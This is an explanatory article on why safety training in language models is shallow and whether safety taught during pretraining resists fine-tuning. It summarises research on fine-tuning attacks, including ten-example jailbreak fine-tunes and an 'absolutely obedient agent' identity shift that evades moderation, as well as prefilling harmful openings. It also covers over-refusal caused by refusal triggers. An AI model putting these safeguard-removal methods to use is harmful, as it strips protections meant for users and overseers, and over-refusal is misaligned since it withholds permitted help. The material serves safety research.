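# Safety Instilled During Pretraining as a Test of Why Safety Training Is Shallow

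## Shallow safety training and the stages at which safety can be taught

Developers who release large language models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware instructions or help with fraud, and the released models usually do refuse. But anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) can remove most of the refusals with a handful of examples. People who fine-tune for an innocent purpose, such as improving the model's arithmetic, often remove some by accident. Researchers call safe behaviour shallow when a small amount of further training, or a simple change of prompt, removes it.

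Several explanations attribute this weakness to developers teaching safety late in training, on little data and under a mathematical constraint. If these explanations are right, safety taught in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, should last longer. Researchers have begun to train models this way.

### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

In an early demonstration from October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass, separately on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories forbidden by the companies' own usage policies, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Alpaca raised the share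 of answers with the worst score from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. Dolly raised it less, to 23.9 and 12.1 per cent. Each comparison used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so the change comes from the fine-tuning.

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, while extra passes over the data did not necessarily do so. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 of these safety examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer about a fifth of the time.

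Fine-tuning with intent to do harm was far more effective. Ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The same ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent after five parameter updates. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten more examples that contained nothing toxic. These gave the model a new name and the character of an absolutely obedient agent, and trained it to open its answers with a cheerful promise to comply. The harmfulness rate reached 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 per cent for Llama-2. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of these ten examples.

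Both models are long out of date, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, standard safety training and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its average rate of compliance with harmful requests across four benchmarks rose by 11.58 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on the same problems, though a smaller loss than after fine-tuning on harmful data. The largest of these three models has 8 billion parameters, so the recent evidence on harmless data concerns small models.

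### Measuring the loss

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. In the notation of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for a model with parameters $\theta$ and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge rates the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}],$$

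where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and the judge is another language model. Lower is safer. Despite the name, the request need not involve any trick; a plain question counts. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is a strict relative of this measure, since it counts only answers with a score of 5 out of 5. Their 31.8 per cent and a rate from a judge who answers yes or no are therefore not on one scale.

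*Benign fine-tuning* is further training on harmless data with no intent to remove safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* adds the useful condition that the data also contain no demonstrations of refusal, so the model gets no practice at refusing. *Adversarial fine-tuning* is further training meant to remove safety or to restore a dangerous capability. Because the distinction depends on intent, the ten examples about the obedient agent count as adversarial even though they look harmless.

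*Tamper resistance* is the amount of further training or other modification that a safeguard withstands before it fails. Measuring it properly requires testing several amounts. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 50 per cent after training on ten harmful examples, 80.3 per cent after fifty and 80 per cent after a hundred, so most of its resistance was gone after ten examples, the smallest number they tried. Many experiments, including that of Shang and colleagues, report only the rise in ASR after one fixed amount of training. This is enough to rank two models trained in the same way, but it doesn't show how much more training the better one would withstand.

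### From raw text to assistant

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training down to the individual data sets. The table shows the training of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model from start to finish. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Stage | Data | Objective | Amount |
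|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics, Wikipedia | Predict the next token | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages, code, synthetic mathematics and questions, some instructions | Predict the next token | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Predict the next token | 50 billion tokens |
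| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with model answers, first with long written reasoning, then without | Predict the tokens of the answer | 45.4 billion, then 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | Favour the better answer | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat prompts | Maximise a score for the answer | about 172,000 prompts |

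In pretraining the model's parameters start out random, and each update makes the token that really came next a little more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to be minimised is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This objective has no term that rewards good conduct or penalises bad conduct. The model learns to predict a fraud manual in the same way as an article that warns against fraud, so only the choice of training documents can favour one over the other.

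Midtraining uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. About 6 per cent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is instructions with answers, and 1.1 billion tokens of that come from Tülu 3, an earlier collection made for post-training (everything developers do to the base model once it is finished). Ettinger and colleagues also take their post-training safety prompts from Tülu 3, so the base model has probably trained on some refusals before its official safety training begins.

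Midtraining's place in the training sequence also varies between models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining (including the long-context stage) and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. By this count, midtraining makes up 29 per cent of SmolLM3's base training, compared with about 2.5 per cent of Olmo 3's. Post-training is a tiny share of the total for both models.

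Most refusals enter training during supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or generate the answers they want, including refusals, and the model learns to reproduce them. The loss has the same form as before, but is summed only over the tokens of the answer, given the system prompt and the user's message. Safety prompts make up 4 per cent of the prompts in Olmo 3's first round of supervised fine-tuning and 5 per cent in the second. If their share of the tokens were the same, they would account for about 2 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of what the model had trained on by then. The true figure may well be lower, because long mathematical reasoning takes up so many of the tokens in the first round.

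A user who later fine-tunes the finished model on GSM8K or Alpaca applies exactly this procedure again, with different answers.

Preference training works on pairs. For each prompt $x$ there is a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and for Olmo 3 many of the pairs simply set a large model's answer against a much weaker model's. About a tenth of the Instruct model's prompts at this stage concern safety. The cap on the length of each answer keeps the whole stage below 9 billion tokens, and the real number is likely far smaller. The method, direct preference optimisation, maximises the average of

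$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, $|y|$ is the length of an answer, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction compares an answer's current probability with its probability at the start. The objective increases as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but each further gain adds less. A larger $\beta$ makes the objective level off sooner, so the model ends up closer to where it began.

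In this way the objective contains a hidden charge for distance from the frozen copy. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, with $p$ the probabilities of the trained model and $q$ those of the reference. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin its answer with a word of refusal or compliance, and training shifts the probabilities to 90% for refusal and 10% for compliance. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes this divergence.

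Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, to allow freer updates, and they describe removing it as common practice. An explanation of shallow safety that relies on the KL constraint therefore applies to some stages of post-training and may not apply to others.

The same stage also shows that further training does not always erode safety. It can raise safety as a side effect, at least when the same developers choose the data and watch the scores. The list of reinforcement-learning data has no safety category, and the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on the developers' own safety tests fell from 89.9 to 87.6. But the score of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rose from 65.3 to 68.8, and to 83.6 when the developers extended the run.

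### Teaching safety earlier

Developers can act on safety during pretraining in three ways. They can leave text out, by scoring documents for harm or dangerous subject matter and dropping those that score too high. They can rewrite or add text to teach safe conduct. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), for instance, turns harmful web pages into explanations of the harm, dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses the other, and articles with a moral lesson. Finally, developers can add text about how AI systems behave, to shape how the model acts when it later takes the role of one.

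All three take much more compute than training on a few thousand refusals at the end, since they require a new training run from the start or something close to it. The argument for them begins with why safety training might be shallow. Shang and colleagues argue that post-training uses a comparatively small data set and a limited number of updates, and often changes the model's weights only modestly, so it may leave safe behaviour on the surface, where later training can overwrite it. Pretraining comes first, can spread safety-relevant text over trillions of tokens, and has no reference model to stay close to. If safety is shallow because it is taught late, at small scale, or under a constraint to stay close to a reference model, then safety taught in pretraining should withstand more fine-tuning than safety added afterwards.

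In 2023, Qi and colleagues listed a version of this remedy, stricter selection of pretraining data, among the possible defences. They expected it to reduce the scope and severity of harmful behaviour but not prevent it, because a model trained mainly on suitable text may still generalise to harmful answers. The inference could also fail because fine-tuning may overwrite any behaviour that its data do not reinforce, regardless of when the model learned it. In that case, refusals taught early in training would be as easy to lose as those taught near the end.

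## Explanations that blame late, small or constrained training

Ordinary safety training comes late, uses little data, and is under some constraint to keep the model near its starting point. If the model stops refusing harmful requests after a little fine-tuning, any of these features could be the cause. Each is the basis of a separate explanation with its own evidence and mathematics, and an experiment that supports one may have little bearing on the others.

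### Lateness: a thin layer over existing abilities

By the time developers teach a model to refuse, it has already learned much of what a harmful answer would contain. Safety training may not erase that knowledge. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely erases existing abilities. In their experiments, it usually left them in place and added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper.

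Under their definition, a model possesses a capability, such as counting the letter a in a string, if a linear function of its activations at some layer gives the right answer for every relevant input. A model can have the capability even if its output shows no sign of it. If $f$ is the old capability and fine-tuning makes the model compute $g(f(x))$ instead, then $g$ is the wrapper, and removing $g$ restores $f$.

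To test this, Jain and colleagues pretrained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Among other tasks, it learned to count the letters a, b or c. They then fine-tuned it to count only b, using strings designed to contain exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. When only about one in a thousand counting questions during pretraining had been about b, the model learned this shortcut and did well on new strings only if they also had one more b than a.

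Judging by its answers, this model appeared to have lost the ability to count a's. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons, chosen for their effect on the old task, restored the ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could also recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. With retraining, the model relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 iterations when b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 when b had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining, and had never been able to count a's, needed 4,500 iterations and a higher learning rate.

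In a further experiment, closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with requested features, then used three fine-tuning protocols to stop them writing plot twists. The most effective protocol reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 iterations, the fine-tuned model produced them in 44 or 56 per cent of its stories, depending on the learning rate of the earlier fine-tuning, and the control in 31 per cent. After 300 iterations, the figures were 69 or 81 per cent against 44. Nearly all of these percentages correspond to counts out of sixteen stories, so small differences mean little, but the fine-tuned models were ahead at both points. By 3,000 iterations the control had caught up, at 81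 per cent, so leaving twists out of pretraining had delayed the behaviour but not prevented it.

If refusal is a wrapper of this kind, it should be easy to remove. Jain and colleagues conclude that a practitioner can remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model on a task that seems unrelated to safety. However, none of their experiments involved refusals, and their models were tiny by current standards.

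Maini and colleagues apply the same idea to safety, under the slogan that alignment is not unlearning. They draw on unlearning research, which tries to make a trained model forget particular material, to argue that unsafe information is difficult, if not impossible, to remove once a model has absorbed it. They conclude that post-training suppresses or redirects harmful capabilities but leaves them intact. Under their Outer Onion Hypothesis, post-training removes risks near the surface of a model's behaviour, but risks absorbed early in pretraining lie in the core, and if the core is unsafe, no amount of tuning on the outer layers will be enough.

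Maini and colleagues' evidence for their onion metaphor is behavioural; they did not look inside their models for a core. They put a special marker token into unsafe passages, and the resulting safety survived benign fine-tuning much better when the markers were present from pretraining onwards than when they appeared only in instruction tuning. But a pretraining corpus has room for far more marked text than a fine-tuning set, so the comparison changed the amount of training on the markers as well as its timing. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) builds the same idea into a mathematical theory of jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) by assuming that alignment does not eliminate the harmful answers a model acquired in pretraining.

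The lateness account explains well why harmful abilities survive safety training, but it doesn't by itself show that safety taught early would survive later training. If fine-tuning always adds a wrapper, then fine-tuning a model with a safe core on harmful requests and compliant answers would add a wrapper of compliance. The model would comply, and its old refusals would persist only in the sense that a little retraining could bring them back. Maini and colleagues' reasoning works better for benign fine-tuning. If training on school mathematics only removes the outermost layer, a model that was safe before post-training has less harmful behavior underneath to expose.

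Jain and colleagues' results also leave open whether the added layer is thin because it was trained late. They define fine-tuning as further training on a smaller data set, at a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining, so in their experiments late training is also small and gentle. The learning rate clearly mattered. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the probe could still detect the old counting ability under nearly all conditions. At a tenth, the probe's accuracy dropped when the model had seen little of the new task in pretraining. In a separate set of models, which had the counting program written directly into their weights, fine-tuning changed the attention pattern only at the higher rate and only when the data offered no shortcut. The wrapper may therefore result from small training steps, regardless of when they are taken.

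### Small scale: the elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the size of the pretraining data makes language models elastic, meaning that they tend to return towards the behaviour they acquired in pretraining when someone trains them further. Elasticity consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model, the faster it goes back when the training is reversed. Ji and colleagues explain the effect of data size on both by analogy with a spring.

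Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that predicts text can also encode it, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which it gives probability $p$. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one eighth takes three. The total number of bits for a document is the pretraining loss in different units, so a model with a lower loss on a data set compresses it into a shorter file. They therefore use the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) to measure how well a model fits each part of its training data.

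They simplify the data as well. The vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1, so that all possible texts form a branching tree, with a probability attached to each branch. A finite model can learn the tree only down to some depth, which grows with the size of the model. When training covers several data sets $\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2, \dots$, the model learns the branch probabilities of the combined data, which are an average weighted by size:

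$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\, p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}.$$

A large data set dominates the average, so the model fits it closely and has little capacity left for a small one. Ji and colleagues compare this to an economy in which resources go to the big city before the villages.

Now let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set that someone adds later, the perturbation. Write $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$. To put different data sets on one scale, they define a normalised compression rate $\tilde\gamma_i = \log M - \gamma_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is the ordinary compression rate on $\mathcal{D}_i$ and $M$ is the number of end points in the tree. The elasticity theorem is that, for very large $k$ and very small $l$,

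$$\frac{d\tilde\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\tilde\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the perturbation grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, and its supervised fine-tuning included at most about 2 billion tokens of safety examples, so $k$ would be at least about 3,000.

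Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer spring stretches further, and stretch multiplied by stiffness is the same for each. Data volume corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and a data set corresponds to stretch.

The theorem does not depend on the order of training. It describes a model that has fitted the union of all three data sets, so its result would be the same if the refusals had come first and the web pages last. Elasticity is therefore an argument about the volume of data, and by itself gives no reason to teach safety early. The argument implies that making $k$ smaller would help. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective way to make a model's final behaviour easier to shape, though they consider it too expensive.

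Much also depends on Ji and colleagues' assumptions that the data sets are independent and that the probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed curve, in which a few items carry much of the total) with identical parameters. They name these assumptions as the main limitation of the theory. Under them, every possible text has some probability in every data set, so web pages and refusals overlap everywhere. If the three data sets did not overlap at all, a text from the pretraining data would have probability $k\,p^{\mathcal{D}_1}/(k+1+l)$ in the combined data, and a text from the alignment data would have probability $p^{\mathcal{D}_2}/(k+1+l)$. Increasing $l$ would then lower the logarithm of both probabilities by the same amount, because the $k$ in the first numerator cancels out. The overlap between real refusals and real web pages lies somewhere between these extremes.

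The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the definition of $\tilde\gamma_i$, the compression rate has a minus sign, so a higher value means shorter codes and a better fit. But Ji and colleagues describe smaller values as better and interpret the positive derivatives in their theorem as a loss of fit, when by the formula they would be gains. The ratio $k$ is the same either way, but the theorem alone does not establish that a perturbation makes a model worse at its alignment data, so experiments have to show this.

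To test for resistance, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three data sets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier versions, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. The training loss was lower in the first case in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were substantial (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on Alpaca) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on a truthfulness data set). The result is consistent with a pull towards the pretrained state, but it would also occur if earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, because more predictable text gives a lower loss.

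The rebound experiments bear more directly on safety. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models first trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better and fell faster before levelling off. The pattern was the same when the negative reviews came first, and when direct preference optimisation replaced the second stage. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters), and a model with 72 billion parameters also showed elasticity. In TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released copies from different points in pretraining, the fall was steeper after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

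The TinyLlama comparison comes closest to testing data volume, since later copies have seen more text. Their safety and sentiment scores fell faster, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the proof, the rate of change for the alignment data shrinks roughly as $1/k$ when $k$ is large, and only its ratio to the even smaller rate for the pretraining data grows. More pretraining should therefore make the effect of the alignment data fade more slowly in absolute terms. A simpler explanation is that a better-trained model learns faster from any further training, including training on unsafe answers. The rebound is a solid observation, but the compression argument supports it less well than the analogy with springs suggests.

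Later work has mostly adopted the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a method paper from April 2026, uses the elasticity framework as its theoretical basis without testing the theorem. But Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested the rebound again. They briefly instruction-trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned them to be safe, and then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety fell quickly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. When they instead trained models to misbehave and then trained them on benign answers, the models returned to normal just as readily, within a few steps. So whatever causes the rebound also works against bad behaviour learned late in training.

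Huang and colleagues derive the rebound from the mechanics of fine-tuning, without any appeal to the size of the pretraining data. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model will give an aligned answer and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$. Let $q^+_i$ be the probability of token $i$ coming next if the answer turns out to be aligned, and $q^-_i$ the same for an answer that is not. In the simplest case, where training on one token has no effect on others, the part of each update that opposes the model's current state is proportional to

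$$-\,\pi^+\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_i (q^-_i)^2.$$

A model that nearly always refuses has $\pi^+$ close to 1, so the first term dominates and pushes towards compliance. The push is stronger if the refusals are all alike. At the opening position, the first sum equals 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, but 0.1 if ten opening words are equally likely. Huang and colleagues therefore expected a model trained on uniform refusals to lose its safety sooner. They compared four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed template to refusals in many styles. Among models with equal levels of safety, those trained on more uniform refusals lost it faster, whether they were then trained on harmful answers or on Alpaca.

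Huang and colleagues also gave models safety training of different lengths, reversed it until all of them scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the safety training. The models with the longest initial training relearned fastest, which a pull towards the pretrained state can't explain. Models with equal safety scores can therefore retain different amounts of their earlier safety training, even when all of it came after pretraining. They think this finding complements elasticity, which in their view accounts for the pull but not for the lasting effect of earlier training. Their theory assumes that examples influence one another in roughly the same pattern throughout fine-tuning, and it covers only supervised training on limited data. They say only that their experiments are consistent with the theory, because the forces it describes are too complex to measure in a large model.

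### Constraint: closeness to a reference model

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour without ruining its prose has a reason to limit how far the model moves. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens otherwise. If training only maximises a reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and in practice fluency and diversity suffer. So developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtract a KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a reward $r(x,y)$, they maximise

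$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

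$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this into the objective and write out the KL divergence as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference model cancels, which leaves

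$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so training can do no better than $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

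For safety, the relative probability of harmful and safe answers matters most. Take a harmful answer $h$ and a safe answer $s$ to the same prompt. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(h\mid x)}{\pi^*(s\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,s)-r(x,h)}{\beta}\right).$$

The odds of a harmful answer after training are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on $\beta$. The same formula holds for harmful and safe answers as groups if all harmful answers to a prompt earn one reward and all safe answers another. The factor is greater than zero for any finite reward, so the trained model can still give any harmful answer that the reference model could give, only less often. Korbak and colleagues point out that, to rule such answers out, a developer would have to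 choose a different target, one that multiplies the probability of every forbidden text by zero.

This is the most exact argument for starting with a safer model. Suppose two developers apply the same rewards and the same $\beta$ to two reference models, and one model's odds of giving a harmful answer are a tenth of the other's. After training, its odds are still a tenth of the other's.

But the formula also limits this argument. A large difference in reward, or a small $\beta$, can make the odds as low as a developer likes, so the constraint preserves some influence of the reference model but doesn't determine how much. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than the raw base model. That stage has no KL penalty and already includes refusals, so the base model's habits affect the final odds only as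 far as supervised fine-tuning has left them in place. Common training algorithms also only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges, so a real model may not end up at $\pi^*$.

A looser version of the account needs no explicit penalty. A model that takes few training steps at a low learning rate cannot get far from where it began. This version also covers stages where the formula doesn't apply, including supervised fine-tuning and the last stage of Olmo 3, where the developers dropped the penalty. The two versions may differ little in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance, and proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, has its own term that limits each step.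 Jain and colleagues found that higher learning rates altered their models more deeply, which supports the looser version, although that version has no formula for how much of the starting model remains.

The rebound experiments are evidence that the explicit KL penalty isn't the whole explanation. Ji et al. and Huang et al. made their models safe by supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty, and the safety was still shallow.

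Neither version explains why a model that is close to an unsafe model would go back to it. The odds formula describes the model at the end of its safety training. Later fine-tuning on arithmetic usually has no penalty keeping the model near the old reference model, and could move it in any direction. The short distance explains why a small change towards the unsafe model would be enough to undo the safety training, but not why training on arithmetic would move the model that way. Elasticity and the wrapper hypothesis both try to explain the direction. Elasticity proposes a pull towards the pretraining distribution, while the wrapper hypothesis proposes that old abilities resurface once something disturbs the layer on top.

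### Order, quantity and distance

A developer who usually trains on a billion tokens of refusals last could move them to the beginning and change nothing else. The lateness account is a reason to expect more robust refusals from this change, but the elasticity theorem is not, because the combined data stay the same.

She could instead leave the refusals at the end and write a hundred times as many. With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, $k$ would fall from 6,000 to 60. If the elasticity argument is right, this should make the safety data much less vulnerable relative to the rest. Someone who thinks safety training only adds a wrapper would expect a smaller benefit, because the harmful abilities formed earlier would still be underneath. Under a strict KL penalty, the extra text might do very little, because once training has reached the optimum $\pi^*$ on the prompts that matter, more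 examples with the same rewards don't change that optimum.

She could instead keep the billion tokens at the end, remove the penalty and raise the learning rate, so that the same refusals can change the model more. This tests only the constraint explanation, which is that safety is shallow because training was kept from changing the model much. The change may also damage the model's other abilities, and a weaker model can look safer merely because it fails at harmful tasks too.

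Safety pretraining normally makes all of these changes in one go.

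## Rival explanations, their predictions and a fair test

Some explanations attribute the shallowness of safety training to how developers do it, which is late, on a small scale and with the model kept close to a reference model. Others attribute it to what the model learns, and these give less reason to expect that the same refusals would last longer if developers included them in pretraining.

### Refusal only in the first tokens

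*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, while its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer stay close to those of the base model. Anything that gets the model past the opening therefore bypasses most of the safety training.

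The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of a harmful opening. Ordinary safety data provides little signal for changing the second, the probability that the model continues after such an opening. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

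Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues made the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, so it could already continue a refusal. Giving the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful answers to 42.1 per cent. They also fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 88.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but 4.6 per cent with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens. This links the loss of safety to the opening tokens, although only someone who controls the fine-tuning can apply such a penalty.

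The model seems able to detect harm even at points in an answer where it no longer refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal states separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is strongest at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, when these are inserted partway through the answer.

On this account, moving the same refusals into pretraining should change little, because they would still begin with "I cannot". Different text might help, such as passages that start to give harmful instructions and then turn away. Qi and colleagues tested this idea in post-training. They trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests, and about half the time they placed the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This cut the ASR from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent when the model's answer was started with five harmful tokens. The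 model also lost less safety in benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of preference training, also applied in post-training, suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. A developer can therefore deepen refusals without changing the stage at which the model learns them.

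### Surface cues of harmful requests

A data set that pairs harmful requests with refusals also pairs the harmless wording in those requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn this pairing too, so a phrase such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video becomes a cue to refuse. They call these cues refusal triggers.

The researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful training requests into harmless ones while keeping as much of the wording as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 initially refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless requests. After training on the harmful originals, mixed with ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4 per cent of them. It refused only 45.4 per cent of the loosest paraphrases, as one would expect if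 wording matters. In the main experiment, a model whose harmless training data came from Alpaca refused 95.8 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. When 248 of the rewritten requests replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples, that rate fell to 1 per cent, while compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent.

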